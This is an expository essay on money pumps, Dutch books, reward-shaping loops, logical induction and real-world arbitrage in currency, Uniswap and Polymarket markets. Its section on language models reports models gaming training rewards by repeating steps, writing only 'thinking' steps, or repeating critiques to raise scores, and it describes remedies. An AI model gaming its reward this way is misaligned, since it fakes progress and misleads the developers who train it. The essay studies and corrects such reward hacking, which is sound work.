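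The main danger to the exploiter is that someone wrote a list with a solution in mind. Suppose the exploiter sells tickets on 1,000 lists, ten of which have hidden solutions. The exploiter receives 50 dollars and pays out at most 10. The exploiter still profits on average if fewer than one list in 20 has a hidden solution. But if the agent supplies the lists, the agent can hide solutions in them and win the exploiter's money, as the exploiter did with the product of two primes.

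Accepting some risk also gives the exploiter many more targets, including perfectly coherent agents who are badly informed.

### Loops that the agent finds for itself

Sometimes the agent does the search itself as it learns. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that tries different actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring the most reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may never find it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can create loops of actions that bring more reward than finishing the task.

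Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

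Klassen gives a simpler version with four places in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between places costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal:

| Rewards | One move forward | One move back | Both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Bonus of 3 forward, penalty of 3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

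With the bonus alone, riding straight to the goal earns 106, while each trip back and forth earns 1. After 107 such trips, the program has earned more than it would by riding straight there, and it can continue indefinitely. A matching penalty for moving back removes the incentive to go back and forth.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close it is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Around any loop through states $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k$ and back to $s_1$, the extra rewards add up to:

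$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\cdots+[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_k)]\;=\;0$$

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards sum to zero. On a route from the start to the goal, only the potentials at the two ends remain. The extra rewards therefore add the same total to every route and can't change which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse way of behaving optimal in some environments.

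#### Discounting

Reinforcement learning programs often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The extra reward must then be $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. If the designer uses plain differences instead, loops can again produce a net gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 earns 3, and moving back one step later loses 3, which is discounted to 2.97, so the program gains 0.03. With the corrected formula, the first move earns 2.97 and the second loses 3, which is again discounted to 2.97, so the two cancel.

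If a loop starts in a state whose potential isn't 0, the discounted rewards around it don't cancel exactly. But over the program's whole future, the extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they can't favour one course of action over another.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes this problem in robots that learn from estimates of their progress on a task. When future rewards are discounted, rewarding each increase in progress without correcting for the discount encourages a robot to reach a state of high progress and stay there instead of finishing. The remedy was to add this correction.

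#### How far the comparison with money pumps goes

A utility function prevents money pumps much as a potential prevents reward loops. If every option has a fixed value to the agent, the gains and losses around any cycle of trades must cancel, so the trades can't all be improvements.

The comparison is only an analogy, because the bicycle program's preferences are not circular. It prefers more reward to less, and riding in circles brings more. There is also no exploiter collecting a fee. The loss falls on the designers, who wanted the bicycle to reach the goal.

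Reward loops show that an incoherence can take a lot of searching to find and still cause losses. The program found the circular route during training that the designers were running anyway, so nobody had to look for it separately. A more capable learning program would probably find such loops sooner.

### Reward loops in language models

Similar loops have appeared in the training of language models. Developers sometimes use a second model to score each step of a model's reasoning, and add up the scores. Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a model could get a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps. One of their remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Most of the terms then cancel, as they do with a potential, and repeating a step with the same score adds nothing. Another remedy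 caps the scores so that most steps get zero and only poor steps are penalized.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper proposes valuing a piece of reasoning by its lowest future step score instead of the sum of those scores, so that adding steps can never raise the value.

Repetition can also raise scores under more complicated scoring systems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for matching human critiques. At first they measured how many of the human points it covered, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to a measure that also accounted for irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised this reward while its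 reward for correct final judgements fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

Language models also create such loops when they design rewards for other programs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for programs learning to move around small grid worlds. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", in which bonuses accumulate whether or not the program completes the task. In a world with a gap in a stream of lava, programs trained with the model's first reward succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% without shaping. Results varied widely between runs, and loops may not explain the whole difference, because the model's rewards also often reflected errors about how the grid world worked.

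Good shaping can still be very useful. In a harder world where the program had to find a key and open a door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with rewards that the language model had revised using feedback from test runs. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added reward gives the program something new to exploit.

One way to avoid the problem is to reward only the final result. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the potential theorem for software that controls language-model agents over a limited number of steps. In this setting, shaping with a potential changes the expected total reward only by a constant. But the experiments used no shaping and rewarded only the quality of the finished task, which removes the loops but gives the learning program no guidance during the task.

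### Meeting a money pump by chance

An agent could also lose money in an environment that isn't trying to exploit it. Suppose an agent receives one offer a day, chosen at random from 1,000 possible trades, and a money pump consists of $k$ particular trades in a particular order. If the trades must come on consecutive days, the expected wait is $1000^k$ days. If the agent can ignore other offers in between, it is only $1000k$ days:

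| Trades in the money pump | Consecutive days | Other offers in between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2,700 years | About 5.5 years |
| 3 | About 2.7 million years | About 8 years |
| 5 | About 2.7 trillion years | About 14 years |

The last column is more realistic in one respect, because an agent who declines an offer keeps what they have and can wait for the next. But it assumes that the agent accepts no other trades, and most agents would accept an improvement if offered one.

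Take the agent with 1,000 ranked options and one reversed pair, and suppose that the agent wrongly prefers the 601st option to the 500th. The agent owns the 500th option, and each day someone offers a random replacement for whatever the agent owns. The agent takes any option they prefer, for a small fee. To go round the cycle, three things must happen:

- The first offer the agent accepts must be the 601st option, not one of the 499 better ones. The chance is 1 in 500.
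- The next must be one of the 100 options in between. The agent would accept 599 options at this point, so the chance is about 1 in 6.
- The first option the agent then accepts from the top 500 must be the 500th. The chance is again 1 in 500.

The total chance is about one in 1.5 million, however many offers the agent receives. The agent nearly always trades up past the fault and never returns to it.

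This protection disappears if the reversed pair includes the agent's favourite option. Suppose the agent wrongly prefers the 102nd option to the first. When they own the first option, they refuse every offer except the 102nd. After taking that, they trade up through the 100 options in between and are certain to reach the first again. This cycle repeats forever and takes about 2,000 offers on average.

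An indifferent environment does less harm to an agent with incoherent beliefs than to one with circular preferences. If an agent with incoherent beliefs will buy or sell each ticket at a single price, and a coin toss decides which side they take, their profit averages zero over the tosses, whichever tickets pay out. Random offers don't protect an agent with circular preferences in the same way, because that agent accepts each swap around the cycle in one direction and refuses it in the other.

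Offers in real environments are rarely independent and random. An online shop, for example, might recommend products based on what a customer has just bought. If accepting one trade makes the next trade in the cycle likely, the waiting time falls sharply. When each trade in a three-trade money pump has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being offered each day, the wait for all three on consecutive days is about a billion days. If the second and third trades each have a 1 in 10 chance of coming the day after the previous one, the wait falls to about 100,000 days.

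If all the trades are always available, the agent doesn't have to wait. Ben, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, could walk into a shop that exchanges any of the three for a fee and keep trading around the cycle until he runs out of money or changes his mind. The shop owner doesn't need to know anything about his preferences.

Repetition alone makes less difference. If 1.5 million copies of the agent with the reversed pair at 500 and 601 each started with the 500th option, about one of them would go round the cycle, and the average loss per copy would be tiny. Repetition becomes more dangerous when the environment changes in response to what sells. A shop that varies its offers at random and keeps the most profitable ones is running a guided search, even if its owner doesn't know about money pumps.

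## Coherence judged against exploiters with limited computation

By the usual standard, an agent that can't factor a 1,000-digit number is incoherent. A weaker standard requires only that the agent withstand exploiters who can compute their bets efficiently. Logical induction applies this idea to beliefs, and a later theory applies a similar one to choices. Computable agents can meet the standards of both theories, but these standards allow large losses along the way.

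### Why no agent can meet the full standard

An agent with enough time can always find coherent prices for a finite list of claims about the weather, but no method of calculation can give coherent prices to all claims about what computer programs will do.

Suppose an agent has a method for pricing every claim of the form "this program will output 1". If the program outputs 1, running it proves the claim, so the only coherent price is 1. If it outputs 0, the only coherent price is 0. Someone can write a program, Q, that calculates the agent's price for "Q will output 1", then outputs 0 if that price is above one half and 1 otherwise. The agent's price is therefore wrong by at least one half, and anyone who runs Q can exploit the agent with a single bet.

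The exploiter needs only slightly more computation than the agent used to set the price. Giving the agent a better method doesn't help, because someone can write another program about the new method. So no agent can meet the standard unless the standard allows some incoherence or limits the exploiter.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) limit the exploiter's computation. Every day, their agent posts a price for each claim in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and must buy or sell tickets at those prices. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved claims. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The agent tries to price claims sensibly long before the prover reaches them.

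A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, given all the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. To value a trader's cash and tickets, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of making the claims true or false that is logically consistent with the prover's list so far. Each of these is a plausible world. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, and $W(\cdot)$ is the value of some holdings in world $W$, the trader exploits the agent when the set

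$$\{\,W(T_1+T_2+\cdots+T_n)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. The trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains grow forever. The logical induction criterion says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent. An agent that meets it is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the prover publishes this theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 dollars. From then on, the trader gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the agent.

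If the prices of "A" and "not not A" differ, a trader can buy the cheaper ticket and sell the other without understanding either claim. It can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. If the prover publishes "A or B", a trader who paid 5 dollars in total for ten tickets on A and ten on B has holdings worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

In one respect the criterion is stricter than the absence of Dutch books, since a trader can exploit the agent without a guaranteed profit. Suppose nobody can prove or disprove a claim, and the agent prices it at 1 cent on the first day and halves the price each day after. A trader who buys one ticket a day spends less than 2 cents in total, but each ticket pays a dollar if the claim is true. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price of such a claim approach zero.

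The criterion also forces each price to converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying tickets at 40 and selling them at 60 forever. The prices must also be coherent in the limit, because some trader would profit steadily from a lasting violation of the addition rule.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before the prover confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. The inductor's price on day $n$ for "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the prover won't finish running the program on that input for years. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties of good reasoning from the same criterion, and they take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is.

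### How the algorithm withstands every trader

The algorithm that meets the criterion runs the traders itself, so nobody outside has to find its mistakes. It works through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, adding the $k$-th on day $k$. Each trader has copies with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and the algorithm scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It then combines all these trades into one trader, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to trader $k$'s copy with a budget of $b$ dollars.

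Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. With a single claim, it could raise the price while the trader would buy and lower it while the trader would sell. Either it reaches a price at which the trader does neither, or the trader is still buying at 1 dollar or selling at zero, where no profit is possible. For many claims, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm approximates them closely enough that the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$.

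These gains add up to less than 1 dollar over all time. If any single trader could exploit the agent, the combined trader could too, because it holds a fixed share of that trader and its other parts can lose at most 2 dollars in total. So no trader on the list can exploit the agent.

The argument only works if trades change gradually as prices change. Consider the claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents". A trader who bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would gain about 50 cents or more every day, whatever the price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only strategies that vary continuously with prices, as if traders could read prices only to a limited precision. The criterion doesn't cover exploiters who can act on exact prices, even if they use very little computation.

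### Losses and incoherence that the criterion allows

A logical inductor may lose money to every trader, as long as no efficiently computable trader's possible gains grow without limit. The proof also limits how much each trader can gain from this particular algorithm. Since the combined trader gains less than 1 dollar and its other parts lose at most 2, trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gains less than $3\times 2^{k+b}$ dollars after joining:

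| Trader's place on the list | Budget | Upper limit on its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 dollar | 12 dollars |
| 10th | 10 dollars | About 3.1 million dollars |
| 20th | 10 dollars | About 3.2 billion dollars |
| 100th | 10 dollars | About 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> dollars |

Actual losses could be far smaller, and a designer could put the most worrying traders at the top of the list. But the list includes all efficient programs, and only a few can be near the top, so the guarantee is very weak for most programs.

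The agent can also be badly incoherent on any given day. Each day the algorithm gives a positive price to only finitely many claims and prices the rest at zero. So for some claim A, both "A" and "not A" are priced at zero, and anyone who took a ticket on each would collect a dollar for free. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the agent meets the criterion, so an agent could post nonsensical prices for a million days and still be a logical inductor.

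There is also no way to compute a deadline for repairing the errors. Suppose a program could compute, for each theorem and each tolerance, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that tolerance of 1. The price of a claim that isn't a theorem settles below 1. One could therefore test any claim by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that is still too low after its deadline. One of these searches would always succeed, which would give a method for deciding whether any claim is provable. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists.

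### The running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and candidate prices, but it is certainly enormous. The algorithm finds its prices by trying candidates one after another. To enforce a trader's budget, it must also go through every possibility to find the plausible world in which the trader's holdings are worth least, which is essentially the step that makes Dutch books hard to find.

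The agent does an exhaustive search to protect itself from traders who have too little computation to do one themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. The theory proves that an agent with limited computation can become coherent in the limit, but not how much checking is enough for a real system. A real agent could run a short list of simple traders against its own prices, much as Kroer and colleagues' market maker checked simple inequalities, but it would be safe only from the traders on that list.

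### A version for choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that makes one decision after another. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also consults a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

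- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have reason to reject it. It must have tested the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a sure amount, which varies, and the value of a remote binary digit of π that it can't compute. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and predicts exactly that reward. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent's estimate of its own reward must eventually be at least the sure amount. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than one half. The digit yields that much on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least about one half. The agent then has to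 earn what it estimates, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when the sure amount is below one half and the sure amount when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this agent resists attempts to extract money from it. If the agent can efficiently identify an option in each round and a reward which that option guarantees, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. So if the agent can always refuse an offer, its average loss from accepting bad ones approaches zero, although its total loss can still grow without limit. For example, an agent that lost 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose 1,000 units in the first million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round.

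The theory also judges each choice only by its immediate reward, which matters for money pumps because they work through a series of trades. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 but leaves the agent only one option in the next round, worth 0.1, while option B gives 0.5 and lets the agent choose between A and B again. Always choosing B would earn 0.5 per round. But A guarantees more immediately, so the theorem requires the agent to choose it almost every time, which earns an average of 0.35 per round. An exploiter who controls later offers could use this against the agent.

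Meeting this standard takes much less computation per round than running Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. If each hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs more time than that only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, the agent can't meet the standard within the limit itself.

The method holds an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The winner chooses the option, pays what it bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again.

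Learning can still be extremely slow. In one of the paper's suggested allowance schemes, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. If the tenth hypothesis had no other income, it would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. A more generous scheme would be faster, but the agent would overestimate its rewards by more in the early rounds.

The agent's beliefs need not become coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard would imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors reach. Learning to avoid steady losses may therefore require less of an agent than learning to be coherent.

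### A single large bet

Long-run guarantees imply little about a single high-stakes bet. An agent could lose everything it owns on the fifth day because of a simple addition error and still meet the standards of both theories. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit and argue that no theory could specify the best way to use a fixed amount of computation on any given problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

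A defender can reasonably reply that long-run guarantees are informative about a bet that resembles many earlier ones. A trader who specializes in that kind of error can win only a limited amount, so an agent with enough experience will mostly have stopped making it. The agent can also keep its stakes low until then. But this gives the agent no protection against a large bet unlike anything it has seen, which an exploiter can choose to offer.

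Testing an agent's current prices requires a different limit on the exploiter. One example is Dragonevskiy's limit of $k$ claims per trader, which applies to a single set of prices rather than to the long run.

### An exploiter with more computation or a secret

Real exploiters may not be bound by the limit on computation. Suppose someone repeats the factoring bet every day, with numbers that grow too fast for the agent to factor in time, and the agent keeps pricing each possible last digit at 0.25. An exploiter who knows the right digit gains about 0.75 a day forever. If no efficiently computable trader can predict the digits, the agent still meets the logical induction criterion.

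One reply is that the limit on exploiters' computation can be higher. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the choice of polynomial time rather arbitrary and states that a logical inductor's prices on an increasingly sparse selection of days also withstand traders who take exponential time. In effect, the agent gains protection by thinking much longer before it posts each price. But the program Q shows that this can't protect it from everyone, because an exploiter can always use slightly more computation than the agent.

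A better reply is to let the agent refuse bets. A logical inductor has to trade with anyone at its posted prices. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem puts no limit on the exploiter's computation or private knowledge, and requires only that the agent can efficiently recognize a safe option. If their agent can always decline the factoring bet, its average loss shrinks to zero even though it never learns to factor.

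The same holds against an exploiter who can run the agent's own program. In one example, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5. The second option therefore pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. The agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time, without working out how the exploiter predicts it.

An agent that has to quote prices can still quote a low price for buying and a higher one for selling. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that such quotes allow no sure loss if at least one coherent set of prices lies between them. In the factoring bet, any of the four tickets could be the one whose coherent price is $1, so the agent would have to offer $0 for every ticket and charge $1, and it would never gain from a trade.

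## When finding an exploit pays: evidence from markets and human subjects

Most agents don't go as far as offering nothing for every ticket and charging the full stake. Whether anyone looks for an exploit against them depends on what the exploit would earn and what the search would cost. An exploiter comes out ahead when:

$$R \times S \times (m - c) \;>\; Q \times k$$

On the left, $R$ is the number of times the exploiter can use the exploit, $S$ is the total stake each time, $m$ is the margin and $c$ is the trading cost per unit of stake. On the right, $Q$ is the number of queries the search takes and $k$ is the cost of each query, including computation.

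Suppose a search takes 10,000 queries at 1 cent each, or 100 dollars in total, and turns up the three stock bets with their margin of 0.0111. If trading costs 0.005 per dollar staked, the exploiter keeps 0.0061. With 100 dollars staked in each round, the results are:

| Who the exploiter trades with | Rounds | Total staked (dollars) | Profit before search cost | Profit after search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
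| One agent that stops after three rounds | 3 | 300 | 1.83 | −98.17 |
| One agent that goes on for 200 rounds | 200 | 20,000 | 122 | 22 |
| 1,000 copies of an agent, each stopping after three rounds | 3,000 | 300,000 | 1,830 | 1,730 |

More rounds or larger stakes can make up for an expensive search, but not for high trading costs. With a trading cost of 0.012 per dollar staked, the exploiter loses money in every row and loses more with each round.

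The exploiter also has to search before knowing what it will find, so $Q$ has to include the queries used in searches that fail. This can discourage people from looking at all. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) describes an "arbitrage paradox" that goes back to the economists Grossman and Stiglitz. If a market never offered a sure profit, nobody would have a reason to monitor its prices, and sure profits could then appear. So some incoherence should survive even among clever traders, up to roughly the point where finding it is worth the cost.

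### Spreads and stake limits

An agent can raise the exploiter's trading cost by widening its bid-ask spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Walley showed that the agent is safe from a sure loss once a coherent set of prices fits within its spreads.

Each of the three stock prices is 0.0111 away from a coherent price. If an agent buys at 0.0111 below its original prices and sells at 0.0111 above them, every spread includes a coherent price, and the three bets earn nothing. In general, half the spread has to be at least as large as the margin for the bets to earn nothing.

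Spreads are a useful defence against hard-to-find exploits because the same spread on every ticket works wherever the agent's incoherence is. But the agent needs some idea of how large its worst margin could be. A small spread is enough against a long ring of claims, because the margin shrinks as the ring grows. For the random parity equations, the margin can be close to one half, so a safe spread would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

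Spreads also drive away honest customers. A bookmaker who competes with others can't charge much more than they do, however incoherent the odds.

Limits on the stake reduce how much the exploiter can bet, but not the profit per dollar. The exploiter needs every bet in the exploit to be large enough, so the bet with the smallest limit determines the size of the whole set.

Exploits in ordinary financial markets face both obstacles. *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (Wang, Pennock and colleagues, 2021) notes that closely related stock options trade separately on exchanges, which can leave their prices inconsistent. But transaction costs, and the risk that only some of the trades go through, often stop traders from combining the options to exploit this.

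### Currency cycles that last a second

Searching for an exploit takes almost no effort in the foreign exchange market, because everyone knows which prices to compare. A trader can change euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros, and may end up with more euros than before if the three exchange rates don't fit together. Traders call this triangular arbitrage. It works like a money pump with three trades, although the rates may come from three different banks, none of which is incoherent by itself.

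To check for an opportunity, the trader multiplies the three rates. Suppose one euro buys 1.2065 dollars, one dollar buys 115.72 yen, and one euro costs 139.60 yen:

$$1.2065 \times 115.72 \times \frac{1}{139.60} \;\approx\; 1.000116$$

The result is above 1, so the trader gains 1,159 euros on 10 million. This example comes from *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market* (2008), in which Fenn, Howison and colleagues studied second-by-second prices from the bank HSBC over four weeks in October 2005. They found 10,018 opportunities for the euro, the dollar and the Swiss franc. About 94% were worth less than one basis point (a hundredth of 1%), or 100 dollars on a trade of a million dollars. About 60% lasted no more than a second, and 95% no more than five.

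Earlier studies had found opportunities that lasted much longer, in some cases more than two hours. Fenn and colleagues suggest that those studies went wrong by using indicative quotes, which give customers only a rough price. The HSBC prices were available for trading.

The biggest expense is failing to complete the cycle. If two trades go through and the third price moves first, the trader has to get out of an unwanted position, which typically costs one or two basis points. Suppose the average gain from a completed cycle is 0.4 basis points and the loss from an incomplete one is 1.5. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed, the trader breaks even when:

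$$0.4\,p \;=\; 1.5\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.79$$

For the yen trades, Fenn and colleagues calculate that about 80% of attempts would have to succeed to break even. They simulated a trader who put 1 million euros into each of more than 17,000 yen opportunities. If every cycle had gone through in full, the trader would have made just under 400,000 euros before about 102,000 euros in fees. If a fifth of the attempts at opportunities shorter than a second had failed, the profit before fees would have dropped to around 100,000 euros, leaving nothing after fees. Even that success rate is unrealistic, because many traders compete for the same prices and only the fastest gets them.

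So traders spend money on speed, for example by placing their computers next to the exchange's. Competition shortened the opportunities even during the period studied. Between comparable weeks in 2003 and 2005, the number of opportunities in the franc trades fell from 3,590 to 2,672, and the share lasting less than a second rose from 41% to 64%.

The rates usually offer no profit because of spreads. A trader buys each currency at a slightly higher price than they could sell it for, so the product of the three rates was typically between 0.9999 and 1. Opportunities were most common and disappeared fastest in the busiest hours, when spreads were narrower and prices moved more often.

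These figures are more than 20 years old and come from a market with an unusual number of fast, well-funded exploiters. An agent that only a few people trade with could stay incoherent much longer. Still, the study shows that an exploit can be trivial to find but not worth pursuing.

### Longer cycles on decentralized exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap have similar cycles with different costs. On Uniswap, people swap tokens through pools, each of which sets its exchange rate by a formula. A pool's rate moves only when somebody trades in that pool, so it can easily become inconsistent with the rates in other pools. *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) looked for profitable cycles between ether and two dollar-linked tokens from August 2020 to January 2021, and concluded that the rates did not adjust fast enough.

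A trader on these exchanges can bundle the whole cycle into one transaction that either completes or changes nothing. This removes the risk of getting stuck halfway, which was the main expense in the currency market. Over eleven months, traders on one version of Uniswap completed 292,606 cyclic trades, which brought in total revenue of more than 138 million dollars, or about 470 dollars per trade. Even so, the best unused cycle was persistently worth more than one ether, about 4,000 dollars at the time.

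Yan, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Arbitrage Strategies on Uniswap*, found that profitable arbitrage cycles of three tokens were scarce and earned very little. Longer cycles offered more opportunities and could be more profitable, but as cycles got longer, the median profit fell and very profitable cycles became harder to find.

Fees are one reason why length is a disadvantage. Uniswap's usual fee in those years was 0.3% per swap. If there were 100 tokens and a pool for every pair, the exploiter would face these numbers:

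| Swaps in the cycle | Possible cycles among 100 tokens | Mispricing needed to cover the fees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 323,400 | 0.9% |
| 4 | About 24 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | About 1.8 billion | 1.5% |

The exploiter can detect a profitable cycle quickly, without checking the cycles one by one. Taking logarithms turns the product of the exchange rates into a sum, so standard methods for finding shortest routes through a network apply. Working out how much to trade is harder, because each swap moves the price in its pool.

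If every pair of tokens had a pool and there were no fees, then whenever a long cycle was profitable, there would also be a profitable shorter one. A direct swap between two tokens on opposite sides of the cycle would split it into two smaller cycles. If you multiplied the exchange rates around each smaller cycle and then multiplied the two results, the direct swap's rates would cancel, leaving the product for the original cycle. Since that product is above 1, at least one of the smaller cycles must also have a product above 1. The same shortcut reduces preference cycles to three options. Long cycles matter on real exchanges because many pairs of tokens have no pool, much as Clara had no preference between some of her flats, and because every extra swap has a fee.

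### What traders found on Polymarket

Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, provides a better test of whether exploiters find hidden incoherence. Users trade "yes" tickets, which pay one dollar if a claim turns out to be true, and "no" tickets, which pay one dollar if it turns out to be false. Some markets concern a single claim, while others group several claims of which exactly one must come true, such as the possible winners of an election. Traders price each claim separately, so the prices can be incoherent, unlike those of a market maker that corrects related prices together.

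In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) searched for Dutch books in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025 and contained 17,218 claims. They looked within single claims, where the "yes" and "no" tickets should together cost a dollar, and within single markets, where all the "yes" tickets should together cost a dollar. They also looked for Dutch books combining claims from two markets.

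For example, traders could bet in one market on which party would win Georgia in the 2024 presidential election, and in another on the margin of victory. The tickets on all the possible Democratic margins should together cost as much as the ticket on a Democratic win. Suppose they cost 44 cents in total, while "yes" on a Democratic win costs 48 cents and "no" costs 52. An exploiter can buy all the Democratic margins and the "no" ticket for 96 cents, and exactly one of these tickets will pay a dollar.

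#### Narrowing the search

Polymarket's listings show which claims belong to the same market, but an exploiter has to work out which markets are related to each other. The 10,237 markets in the study form about 52 million pairs. For two markets with $n$ and $m$ claims, a naive check would go through $2^{n+m}$ combinations of truth values. Saguillo and colleagues used several filters to reduce this:

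- They compared only markets with the same topic and closing date. A program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers sorted the markets into seven topics, and its choice was right for 92 of 100 markets that the researchers checked.
- They reduced each market with more than four claims to the four most heavily traded and a fifth that covered everything else. Two markets then had at most ten claims and 1,024 combinations.
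- They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to list the combinations that could actually occur.
- A program rejected answers that broke basic rules, such as having exactly one true claim in each market. It then looked for a group of claims in one market that must come true exactly when a group in the other does.
- The researchers checked the remaining pairs by hand.

The largest set of related markets concerned the American election of November 2024. There were 305 political markets with that closing date, which form 46,360 pairs:

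| Stage | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
| All pairs of election markets | 46,360 |
| The language model gave a usable answer | 41,633 |
| The model judged the markets to be related | 1,576 |
| The program found matching groups of claims | 374 |
| The researchers confirmed the match | 13 |

About one pair in 3,600 passed every stage. Outside the election group, the researchers checked 2,267 pairs and found none that met their definition.

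Of the 374 pairs that reached the last step, 361 were false alarms, so an exploiter who bet on all of them without reading them would mostly have been gambling. In some, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or the Senate with the House of Representatives. In others, the link was only likely, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the election.

#### Where the money was

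Saguillo and colleagues then searched 86 million trades for accounts that had actually made such profits. They estimate a total of about 39.6 million dollars, slightly less than their separate figures add up to:

| Where the incoherence was | Profit (dollars) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on a single claim | 10.6 million | 27% |
| Several claims in one market | 29.0 million | 73% |
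| Claims in two different markets | 95,157 | 0.24% |

Almost all the profit came from incoherence that a trader could find by adding up prices on one page. The most successful account made about 2 million dollars from 4,049 trades, or roughly 500 dollars per trade, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total. Some of these accounts traded so often that they were probably automated. Some finds were lucky, as when one user bought "yes" and "no" tickets on the same claim for less than 2 cents each and made 58,983 dollars in a single trade.

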